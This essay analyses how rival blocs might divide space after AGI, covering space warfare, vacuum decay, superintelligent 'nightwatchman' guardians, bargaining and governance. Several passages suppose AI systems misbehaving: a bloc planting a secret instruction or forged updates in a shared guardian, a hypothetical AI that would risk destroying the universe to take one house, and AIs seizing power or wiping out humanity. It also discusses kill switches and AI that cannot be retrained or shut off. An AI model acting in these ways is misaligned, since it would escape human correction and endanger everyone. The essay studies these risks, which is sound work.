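Writers call space defence-dominant if holding territory there takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who leans towards thinking that it is, argues that a distant attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area, and that the target can make itself hard to hit by moving unpredictably. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and a laser beam takes another century to get there. A solar collector that had changed its speed by one metre a second could by then be six million kilometres from where the attacker expected it. People living on a planet would be much easier to hit, because a planet can't dodge.

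Defenders also have a star's energy and materials at hand, can surround themselves with dust that absorbs the first shots, and can probably rebuild with fewer resources than it takes to send weapons between stars. The attacker won't know for a century whether its strike worked, and must then occupy what is left. One published guess is that defenders would need a fifth of the attacker's energy, or perhaps only a twentieth.

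By contrast, Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that attackers would have the advantage. Nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour any country that took centuries to build. Stone expected destructive technology to keep this advantage, and could not conceive of a defence against self-replicating probes that study a target's defences and redesign themselves to beat them. Stone described this as a minority view and was very unsure of it. Finnveden puts the chance that attackers have the advantage at less than half.

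The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of attack. A bloc that wants more galaxies has to take them intact, which favours the defender. Stone's most convincing examples are weapons that ruin whatever they hit and may kill the attacker too. Defenders might easily hold off conquerors but be unable to stop someone who wanted to destroy everything.

Defences also take time to build. At the nearest star, a probe travelling at 0.999c would arrive only two weeks before one travelling at 0.99c. At a distance of a billion light years, the faster probe would have 9 million years to build them before the slower one arrived. The blocs are therefore more likely to fight over nearby stars than over distant galaxies, unless their probes are almost equally fast.

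If territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, borders will hold, and whoever first fortifies a galaxy will probably keep it. That makes a first-arrival rule more dangerous, because states that arrive late get no second chance. Outsiders also couldn't stop atrocities in a neighbouring galaxy. Forethought warns that one malevolent civilisation could cause far more suffering than factory farming does on Earth while its neighbours looked on. Outsiders could not enforce the bans on slavery and torture in *AI 2040* in a galaxy they could not enter.

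If attack is easier than defence, every settlement near a border threatens its neighbours. Each side would see the other's weapons only as they were years or millennia ago, so inspection from a distance would offer little reassurance. Warning times would also be short. A missile launched from 100 light years away at 0.99c would arrive a year after the light from its launch, and one at 0.999c would arrive five weeks after it. As in Fearon's models, an advantage to striking first could mean that there is no division both sides would prefer to war. Scattered holdings would then be the worst arrangement, because they create the most borders. Deterrence might still work if each bloc hid enough weapons between the stars to strike back.

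### Catastrophes that would cross every border

Strong defences would not help against a disaster that spreads through space by itself. Stone lists several such disasters and gives a rough guess for each. The table gives the physical ones, but the list also includes social collapse, hostile superintelligence and aliens.

| Catastrophe | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
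|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that hunt down life | 100% | 75% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Runaway decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with another universe | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

The 10% figures are little more than placeholders, and Stone writes that 1% would be the conservative choice. Stone also assumes that more than half of all such dangers are still unknown.

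Physicists have studied vacuum decay more than most of the others. The fields that fill empty space may be in a state that is stable but doesn't have the lowest possible energy. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares this to a boulder resting in a high valley, with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. Quantum physics allows the fields to tunnel through the hill. A large enough bubble of the lower-energy state would then grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

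For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues invited 105 physicists to estimate the danger, and 20 replied. Seven put the chance that our vacuum could decay at all at 70–95%, six put it at 50%, often to mean that nobody can know, and seven put it at 10% or less. The average was 45.6%. They also estimated the chance that unlimited technology could trigger the decay, if decay is possible. Eleven said zero, and five said 90% or more. Several of the eleven argued that the hot early universe, or some natural collision since, would already have triggered it. The five argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics permit.

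Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8% for the second question. This must be too low, since five of the 20 answers were at least 90%, which alone brings the average to at least 22.5%. Combining that figure with the first average gives roughly a 10% chance that somebody could trigger vacuum decay. Stone's own estimate is 50%, based on accepting the argument that anything physics permits is achievable. Finnveden objects that physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

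*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, puts the chance that our vacuum could decay at 90% and the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it at about 25%. One way to trigger it would take less than a kilojoule, about enough to warm a cup of water by one degree. But an enormous number of Higgs bosons, which survive for only a tiny fraction of a second, would have to converge on one point in a precisely matched quantum state. Cosmic rays have caused collisions some 50 times more energetic than those in today's largest particle collider, so the next few generations of colliders are safe. That doesn't show that an engineered collision of many particles would be safe, because nothing like it has happened naturally.

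If the seven dangers in the table are independent, Stone's figures imply a 93% chance that at least one is both possible and fatal. Less pessimistic assumptions are that defenders could destroy hostile machines, as Finnveden expects, that vacuum decay is 10% likely to be possible, and that the other five dangers are each 1% likely to be possible. The chance then falls to about 14%, which is still high for something that could end every settlement at once.

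Toby Ord, replying to Stone, shows how settling more planets can first lower the risk of extinction and then raise it. In his example, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone, and survivors can resettle lost planets. Humanity's risk of extinction per century is 10% with one planet and about seven in a million with six. With a million planets it rises to 63%, because any one of them could destroy everyone. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. He has long thought that humanity should bind all its settlements to a common constitution that bans hostile acts, the weapons needed for them and improper seizures of territory.

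### A nightwatchman on every probe

Under Forethought's proposal, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent guardian to enforce such a constitution. Its few duties would be to protect property rights, prevent anyone from destroying the universe, and prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The proposal's name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. The idea of such guardians appears briefly in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, and others had suggested versions of it before.

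The nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage within its own star system. To keep it, the nightwatchman might have to monitor industrial growth and ensure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it. It would also audit how people used computers and other resources. No probe could leave the system without a copy of the nightwatchman, or break any rules the founders had set against racing. Because the copies would travel with the settlers, they could enforce the rules locally at each new star.

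People in different systems could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts, which would solve Earl's problem with Andy. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared purposes such as research. They would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, perhaps after a general vote. They would also accept warnings about newly discovered ways to destroy the universe, though Forethought expects few of these, since most of the science should be finished before anyone leaves.

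A settlement 16 billion light years away, near the edge of the reachable universe, could receive only the messages Earth sent in roughly the next 500 million years. Any rule meant for settlements that far away would have to be nearly final by then.

The nightwatchmen would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and all time, to be far below one. The reachable universe has at least 10²¹ stars, so if each star had a nightwatchman that could fail independently, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in 10²¹. Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve this today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might make it possible.

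The proposal would lock in one set of rules. A code that covered too much and was hard to change could prevent moral progress, while a minimal one would leave loopholes. Forethought therefore wants a long period of reflection before the rules are made final. The surveillance could be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site, and some people would consider a future with such surveillance less worth having.

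Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw, and they would have power over every settlement. If each design had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design everywhere would carry a 1% risk of total failure. Ten independent designs would almost never all fail, but the chance that at least one did would be nearly 10%, and a single rogue settlement might be enough to destroy everything. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

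### Whether rivals could agree on one design

Two blocs would have good reasons to want such a system. Neither gains if the other's settlers destroy the universe by triggering vacuum decay, and both want their borders to hold after their settlers lose contact with home. A ban on triggering vacuum decay should be much easier to negotiate than the size of each side's share.

A ban on astronomical suffering would be harder, since the AI Futures Project still lists defining negative experience as an unsolved problem. Each bloc would suspect the other of choosing a definition that outlawed its way of life. They might settle for a narrower code that protected borders and banned universal weapons but left each bloc free to mistreat its own inhabitants.

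Sharing a design raises the same fear of hidden loyalties as sharing an enforcer on Earth, but the stakes are higher. If one bloc hid a secret instruction in the nightwatchman, it could eventually take every settled star, and nobody could recall the copies. Each bloc could build its own guardian to a common code, but then each would have to trust a rival's machine to restrain that rival's settlers. The blocs could also send two guardians on each probe, one from each bloc, and require both to approve any launch. That would protect against one corrupt design as long as neither guardian could overpower the other, but the guardians might deadlock with nobody close enough to intervene.

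A bloc could also cheat through updates to the guardians. If it could forge updates, it would control the guardians, and if it could easily create digital voters, it might win any general vote on updates. The blocs could require both governments to sign every update, but those governments might not exist in a million years.

All this would have to happen before the first capable probe left. Forethought warns that settlers who left without a nightwatchman might outrun or overpower one sent later. A slow craft that couldn't copy itself would pose no such threat. The blocs would therefore need to control launches throughout the solar system, including those of third parties, while they finished the design. They would lose only a few galaxies for each year they waited, but 80,000 Hours doubts that states and companies could always agree to a serious delay, because they could gain so much by moving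 first. *AI 2040* avoids much of this difficulty because the AI Futures Project assumes that Washington and Beijing have already cooperated to hold back superintelligence.

Blocs that already trust a shared enforcer at home could plausibly agree on a few prohibitions, but blocs without that trust would have little reason to rely on an enforcer they could never inspect again.

### How expansion would end the contest

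If dark energy keeps its present density, the distance between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Once two groups are more than about 17 billion light years apart, nothing that leaves one can ever reach the other. Groups now 10 billion light years apart will reach that point in roughly 9 billion years, those a billion light years apart in about 50 billion years, and close neighbours in about 150 billion years.

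After that, neither bloc could ever invade, threaten, trade with or even observe the other's galaxies beyond its own group. Forethought suggests the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, since a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the rest. If most lives come after this separation, as some theories predict, only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But with the nightwatchmen off, nothing would prevent the survivors from creating suffering on a vast scale.

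Expansion would also limit the damage from vacuum decay before the separation was complete. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread at the speed of light and set off a bubble of vacuum decay as soon as they reach certain galaxies. A bubble that starts behind the frontier never catches up with it. If the settlers set off about 100 bubbles, roughly 12% of the settled galaxies survive, nearly all of them far from Earth. If settlement is slow enough for the bubbles to overtake it, almost nothing survives.

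The expansion of the universe will never separate the galaxies within a group. Two blocs that shared a group would remain neighbours indefinitely, and their nightwatchmen could not safely switch off. A treaty that assigned each whole group to one bloc would avoid this everywhere except in our own group, which contains the Milky Way and Andromeda. Both blocs would want that group because they start there.

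The timetable depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which physicists have less confidence than they used to. The model did not get majority support in a survey of physicists that the Perimeter Institute describes as the largest ever, perhaps because of recent hints that dark energy changes over time. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating for good, distant settlements might never lose contact, and the blocs would have to keep their borders for as long as anyone lived on either side.

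## What a divided future would be worth, and to whom

Suppose two blocs could agree on a border and trust it to hold for billions of years. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, an even split would give each 10 billion. That might be far better than an even chance of getting everything, or no better at all, depending on how much a bloc values extra galaxies once it has many.

### Half for certain against an even gamble

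A party with linear values considers twice as many galaxies twice as good. To such a party, half of space for certain is worth the same as a coin toss for all of it. It would agree to a division only to avoid the losses from war, and those losses create the bargaining range.

Most human wants have diminishing returns, so a first house matters more than a tenth. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler measures large amounts of resources on a logarithmic scale, where going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. On that scale, an even gamble between 20 billion galaxies and one galaxy is worth the same as getting the square root of 20 billion, about 141,000 galaxies, for certain. Half of space would be 10 billion galaxies, about 70,000 times as many.

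Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same idea to the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources. If they compete, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. The base-10 logarithms of these outcomes are 4 and 0, so a 50% chance of each averages 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal could give each side 5,000 units.

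If America has a chance p of winning, it would accept any deal worth more than 10^(4p) units, and China would accept any deal worth more than 10^(4(1−p)). The gain from making a deal is the part of the 10,000 units left over after both minimums are met.

| America's chance of winning | Least America would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
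| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as America's chance of winning everything was between about 8% and 92%, so even a strong favourite could prefer half.

The gain depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, the even gamble would be worth about 3,200 units, and a guaranteed 5,000 would be a modest improvement rather than a fiftyfold one. A promise to treat the loser generously, if believed, would provide much of the benefit of a treaty.

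Increasing returns would have the opposite effect. If a party's satisfaction rose with the square of its share, half of space would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, and the party would want at least 71% before it gave up an even chance of getting everything. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a hypothetical AI of this kind that owns the whole world except for one small house, whose owner can destroy the accessible universe. Taking the house would add less than a trillionth to the AI's memory, but because its satisfaction grows exponentially, it would accept almost certain destruction for a chance at the house. Two such parties would do better to hold a lottery for all of space than to divide it.

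### Which values the blocs would have

Forethought's example assumes that both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control. This is plausible for governments that mainly want security and prosperity for people alive today, but it may be less so once they are enormously rich.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that people buy food, comfort and safety first, and that these take a smaller share of their income as they grow richer. Almost everything else then goes to whichever want fades most slowly as it is satisfied. That might be helping others, but it might also be collecting galaxies for their own sake, building shrines to oneself, or owning more than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it,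 and that they give away about $50 billion. This is weak evidence that great wealth doesn't make people altruistic.

The timing of a bargain could therefore matter. A government that would be content with one galaxy today might want billions later, once its other wants are satisfied. An early deal could give it nearly everything it wanted at the time and leave most of space to a party that values each additional galaxy as much as the last.

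An outsider who doesn't know which bloc has better values might also favour a division. Forethought argues that such a person should prefer a morally diverse future to staking everything on one set of values. But diversity alone doesn't make division better. Suppose one bloc would use its galaxies well, the other would waste them, and nobody knows which is which. An even split guarantees that half of space is used well, while a fight gives an even chance that all or none of it is. If every galaxy counts the same, the two are equal on average. Division is better only if the first galaxies matter most, or if the blocs can trade or learn from each other.

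### What the blocs could gain by trading

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society in which most people want a pleasant, recognisably human future and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want without having to persuade each other.

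Two blocs could do something similar. Suppose bloc A places 90% of the value of space on the 55 galaxies of our home group, while bloc B values every galaxy equally. If they split both the home group and the distant galaxies evenly, each gets half of what it wants. If A instead trades 2 billion of its distant galaxies for B's half of the home group, A gets 94% of what it wants and B gets 60%. They could make this swap before anyone set out, so it would need no more enforcement than the border itself.

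Blocs might also trade because they want different kinds of star system, or because they differ in patience or tolerance for risk. They could even use the same galaxy for two purposes. If one side wanted blissful lives and the other wanted wise ones, they could create people who were both blissful and wise. This kind of trade would need continuing inspection, because either side could quietly drop the feature it didn't care about.

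The gains from trade are smallest when both blocs have linear values and want incompatible things. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two groups devoted to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since nobody can worship both gods. If two equal blocs have linear values, even a perfect trade could at most double what each gets, because each already has half.

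Far larger gains are possible when many people own the shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or with flourishing people of a kind that everyone values. Each owner values copies of themselves 1,000 times as highly as the flourishing people and places almost no value on copies of anyone else. Acting alone, they would all make copies. If they all agreed to switch, each would get a million galaxies of flourishing people instead of one galaxy of copies, which is 1,000 times better by their own values.

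If two rulers with the same tastes owned the million galaxies, they wouldn't switch. Each could at most double the number of galaxies full of flourishing people by cooperating, but would have to give up something 1,000 times as valuable. The same treaty could therefore lead to very different futures depending on whether it gave the galaxies to two rulers or to billions of citizens.

Owners would still need a way to stop one another from enjoying the shared good without paying for it. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even between people with superintelligent help. The calculation also assumes linear values and some agreement about what is worth creating, and neither is guaranteed.

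### How threats could undo the gains

Bargaining also gives each side a reason to threaten what the other cares about. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, someone who doesn't mind cruelty to animals threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless a person who does mind hands over resources. The person threatened ends up worse off whether they comply or refuse.

Secure borders would make the problem of threats worse, because a bloc could threaten to create suffering deep inside its own territory, where nobody could intervene. If a given quantity of resources could do 100 times as much harm as good, a bloc that used 1% of space to carry out its threats would cancel all the good done with the other 99%. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the future could be "worse than nothing". Even if no threat were carried out, decent people might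 lose most of their resources to extortion, since they would be the least willing to make threats themselves.

A treaty could ban threats, but it would have to distinguish them from ordinary offers. A bloc is offering a trade if it asks for payment to stop something it already does for its own reasons, but making a threat if it took up the practice only to be paid to stop. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the bloc would have done if its rival hadn't existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They add that they haven't studied the problem in depth, and that researchers publish little about it because the knowledge might encourage people to make threats.

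### Permanent power for an autocrat

A division could guarantee a dictator a share of space forever. One critic of *AI 2040* fears that if China settled its portion under a binding agreement, a single ruler could have arbitrary power over about 10⁵² people.

A total of 10⁵² lives is possible only if most of them are computer simulations. Bostrom's assumptions in *Astronomical Waste* imply about 10²⁵ simulated lives per star per century. At that rate, half of the reachable stars would produce 10⁵² lives in 2 million to 200 million years, depending on how many stars there are. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans instead, the same half would produce at most 5 × 10⁴⁰ lives in ten billion years, less than a hundred-billionth as many. The objection applies to both totals, since each is far larger than the number of people who have ever lived.

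Defenders of a deal reply that the alternatives may be a war or a single ruler who wins by force. This argument is weaker than it seems. Suppose that America and China are equally likely to win a contest for everything, that China would stay autocratic, and that America has a 75% chance of staying democratic.

| | Contest for everything | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone lives in a democracy | 37.5% | 0% |
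| Chance that nobody does | 62.5% | 25% |
| Average share of space that is democratic | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The average is the same, so the choice depends on which outcome is worse. Someone who most fears the complete loss of freedom should prefer the split. Someone who thinks an autocracy would fill its territory with misery that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for might prefer to gamble. A war would also cause destruction that the table leaves out, and this favours the split. The table also assumes that the blocs divide space in proportion to their chances of winning. If America had an 80% chance of winning, accepting half would leave many more people under autocracy on average than fighting would.

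Forethought suggests that a second system would at least let people compare their own with another, and perhaps move there. But an autocrat could forbid emigration, and in about 150 billion years cosmic expansion would make every other group of galaxies unreachable. Some readers of *AI 2040* expect even dogmatic societies to soften over thousands of years. Others think that believers would ask their AIs to keep them faithful, and that the AIs would be good at it.

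### Whether minimum rules could work

The critic's worry would shrink if every share came with a few unbreakable rules, such as *AI 2040*'s bans on slavery and torture, but somebody would have to define those offences. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy serving. Such minds might count as slaves if the rule defines slavery by ownership, but not if it defines slavery by lack of consent. Torture is no easier to define for minds unlike ours, since some unpleasant experiences may be part of a good life.

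Two governments could agree to ban the clearest cases, such as deliberately torturing simulated humans, without a complete theory and while still arguing about stranger minds. A narrow ban would leave loopholes, but a broad one could let a majority in space prohibit the things that a minority valued most. Forethought notes that most rich countries criminalise MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which by a hedonist's standards may be among the best experiences money can buy.

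Enforcement would be even harder against a bloc that rejected the rules. Past successes mostly involved a much stronger enforcer. Brazil barely enforced its own ban on importing slaves until 1850, when British warships began seizing slave ships in its ports. Brazil then passed an effective law within months. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and Forethought adds that most Mormons now disapprove of it, which shows that people can come to accept rules imposed on them. But if America and China divided space because neither could defeat the other, neither would have the kind of advantage that Britain had over Brazil.

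The bloc that wanted the rules could give its rival galaxies in exchange for accepting them. If the rules reduced the value of the rival's half by 1%, fair compensation would be about 100 million galaxies, or 0.5% of the total. That would be a small sacrifice for a bloc that considered torture much worse than lost territory. But compensation would also reward the rival for pretending to want torture, so the rival could use that threat to extort galaxies.

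Enforcing the rules would then require inspections inside the other bloc's territory. Forethought observes that, from space, computers running blissful minds would probably look much like computers running something else. A monitoring system, or "nightwatchman", on every probe could check, but only if both blocs installed it before the probes left. An autocrat might refuse, since a system that could see every tortured mind could also see how the regime kept power. Democracies would fear that a government could use the same surveillance to find dissidents.

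A minimum code is most likely to work if the blocs make it a condition of the original division, while each can still withhold something the other wants. After settlement, a bloc that rejected the code could ignore it with few consequences.

### Permanent inequality

Even a free society could treat most of its members badly for a very long time. The critic of permanent inequality in *AI 2040* argues that poorer people would lose years of life rather than luxuries. A person with 1,000 galaxies would have about 1,000 times as much usable energy as a person with one, and so could live roughly 1,000 times as long.

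The arithmetic is right, but energy may not be what limits how long a person can live. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all the light the Milky Way gives off in ten billion years, if it could be stored, would power one brain for about 2 × 10⁴⁶ years. No one knows whether any machine, or even ordinary matter, could last that long. For a person who only wanted to stay alive, one galaxy might be as good as 1,000. The difference would matter much more to people who wanted vastly larger minds or huge numbers of descendants.

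Selling claims might not reproduce today's inequality exactly. Suppose every person gets an equal claim to two galaxies, and all the claims together are worth 99 times everything people own on Earth. A person with 0.1% of existing wealth could then buy only about 0.001% of space, but that is still 200,000 galaxies, or 100,000 times an ordinary person's claim.

The rich could gain even more if people sold their claims too cheaply. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the economy. The critic of *AI 2040* cites the same example and would make the claims impossible to sell, lease or borrow against, as many countries already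 do with kidneys.

A ban on sales would also prevent the trades that make a division worthwhile. Someone who cares only about life on Earth would have to keep galaxies that another person badly wants. Forethought prefers lighter protections, such as testing whether sellers understand what they are giving up, letting a mutually agreed AI model cancel foolish bargains later, or capping sales at perhaps 10% of a person's claim.

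The critic also suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell to a later process. That first region contains roughly ten million stars, or about one for every 800 people alive. Later rounds would give people a reason to copy themselves, because someone with a million copies might ask for a million claims. The critic would count all the copies as one person. Blocs would have a similar reason to create citizens if their shares depended on population, and a bloc that did so would be harder to discipline than an individual.

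All of this assumes that property survives. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who expect to trade shares in AI companies for galaxies lack imagination, because a superintelligence could have many goals that would wipe humanity out. A commenter replies that AIs may continue to follow their makers' specifications much as they do now, in which case ordinary ownership could well persist. It seems unwise to plan for only one of these outcomes.

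### Those left out of the room

The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people, but they could divide the galaxies by treaty without consulting anyone else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either government would let other countries cast the deciding vote in a dispute. A co-author from the AI Futures Project argues in the same discussion that its plan would at least spread advanced AI across more companies and countries and let the public see how developers train it.

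Tom Davidson has a plan for countries in this position, which he sets out in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*. He has in mind democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe. They would begin by keeping as much leverage as they could:

- They would build secure data centres for American AI companies and invest in those companies, in return for guaranteed access to the best models.
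- They would support American foreign policy, but threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if America cut them off.
- Later, they would demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centres if America broke its promise.
- Those with nuclear weapons would make sure that they could still retaliate after an attack.

If America pulled ahead anyway, the middle powers would use their remaining leverage to demand a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. Davidson admits that this could look insane to Americans. The arrangement would bind America only if America could not retrain the AI, switch it off or defeat it by military force. Checking that would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting software.

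One reader replied to Davidson that playing America and China against each other could make an already dangerous period chaotic, and saw no way to hand over military power soon enough to reassure the middle powers but late enough to be safe. Another reader thought the middle powers should campaign for a ban on artificial general intelligence instead.

The plan protects countries on Earth but doesn't by itself give them anything in space. An AI that refused to invade Britain could still help America claim every asteroid. The middle powers would need to ask for a share of space, or a veto over claims to it, while America still depended on their factories. Davidson thinks including them could improve the result for everyone, because several parties bargaining over space tend to justify their demands by appealing to shared norms. He also grants that more parties could lead to more war and more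 reckless racing.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests including outsiders through ownership. Companies with shareholders all over the world would develop artificial general intelligence under protections against expropriation. This would give foreigners a stake without a treaty, but mainly those who could afford shares, and only while governments respected their ownership.

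Ordinary citizens of the winning blocs could end up no better off than foreigners, because "America's half" and "China's half" could each belong to a few dozen people. Rulers have always needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence removes this need, since human labour soon becomes worthless and whoever can pay for the most computing power can think better than anyone else. One reader made a similar point to Davidson, that an AI may answer to a small group or to nobody, but few people are trying to build one that is loyal to all Americans and indifferent to everyone else.

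A treaty could require each bloc to distribute its share among its citizens, but the other bloc would have little reason to enforce that. Safeguards adopted before any treaty would be more useful. Forethought proposes training AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. These measures would help people in democracies more than people who already live under an autocracy.

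If AI systems have interests, they might be the largest group with no say. Forethought suggests giving them the right to be treated well and paid for their work, partly because an AI with something to lose has less reason to seize power. A country that did this alone would raise its own costs and help its rival. Giving AIs votes would be harder than paying them, because AIs can be copied and designed to want what their makers choose.

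### Settling early or leaving it open

The case for settling early is that both sides can still lose, so a deal insures each of them against defeat. Once one side has won, that insurance has no value. In the Forethought example, a deal is worth 9,800 units at even odds. If the two governments wait a year and learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning, the gain falls to 6,016 units, whichever one it is. Forethought shows that, under these assumptions, waiting always reduces the expected gain, even when one side is already ahead. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side could offer it a larger share to settle now.

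This argument works only for parties with diminishing returns, who value each additional unit of resources less than the last. If both sides valued every unit equally and fighting wasted no resources, neither would gain from a deal at any time, so they would lose nothing by waiting.

Terms agreed early might also be fairer, because governments that don't know who will come out ahead have a reason to look after the loser. Forethought compares this to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

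But the governments might trade away things they later realized were precious, on the advice of AIs they couldn't check. The expiry dates that Forethought recommends for early rules on space would limit such mistakes. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations on permanent terms started five years later, and the terms took effect four years after that.

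A temporary division of space would be worth much less as insurance than a permanent one. If it expired when one side had a 90% chance of winning, and the two sides then split the gain from a new deal equally, the weaker side would get about 3,010 units instead of 5,000. Both sides would foresee this and spend the years before it expired racing for a stronger position. Intelsat's members did not have this problem because none of them could use the interim period to take over the world.

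The blocs could instead make a small part of the division permanent and leave the rest open. If a bloc values space logarithmically, with one galaxy counted as zero, a guaranteed tenth of space (2 billion galaxies) is worth 90% as much to it as all of space. If each bloc received a permanent tenth, both would have most of the insurance they wanted, and four fifths of space would remain for later generations to allocate. But a guaranteed tenth would give a bloc with linear values only 10% of what it wanted, and it would still be tempted to seize the rest, so the arrangement would need an enforcer or a lasting balance of power.

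Some writers would postpone almost everything for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before committing itself. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) objects that such plans sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice, and favors adapting markets and democracy instead, which can correct their own mistakes. The objection is especially strong in a divided world, because someone would have to stop people from settling space during the reflection, and in an autocracy the autocrat would hold that power.

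A modest form of delay is possible now. Forethought suggests that any new space law or treaty should make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. Few people would oppose such a clause today, because few expect to leave the solar system. The clause would restrain a future leading state only if that state still had something to fear or gain from the countries enforcing it.
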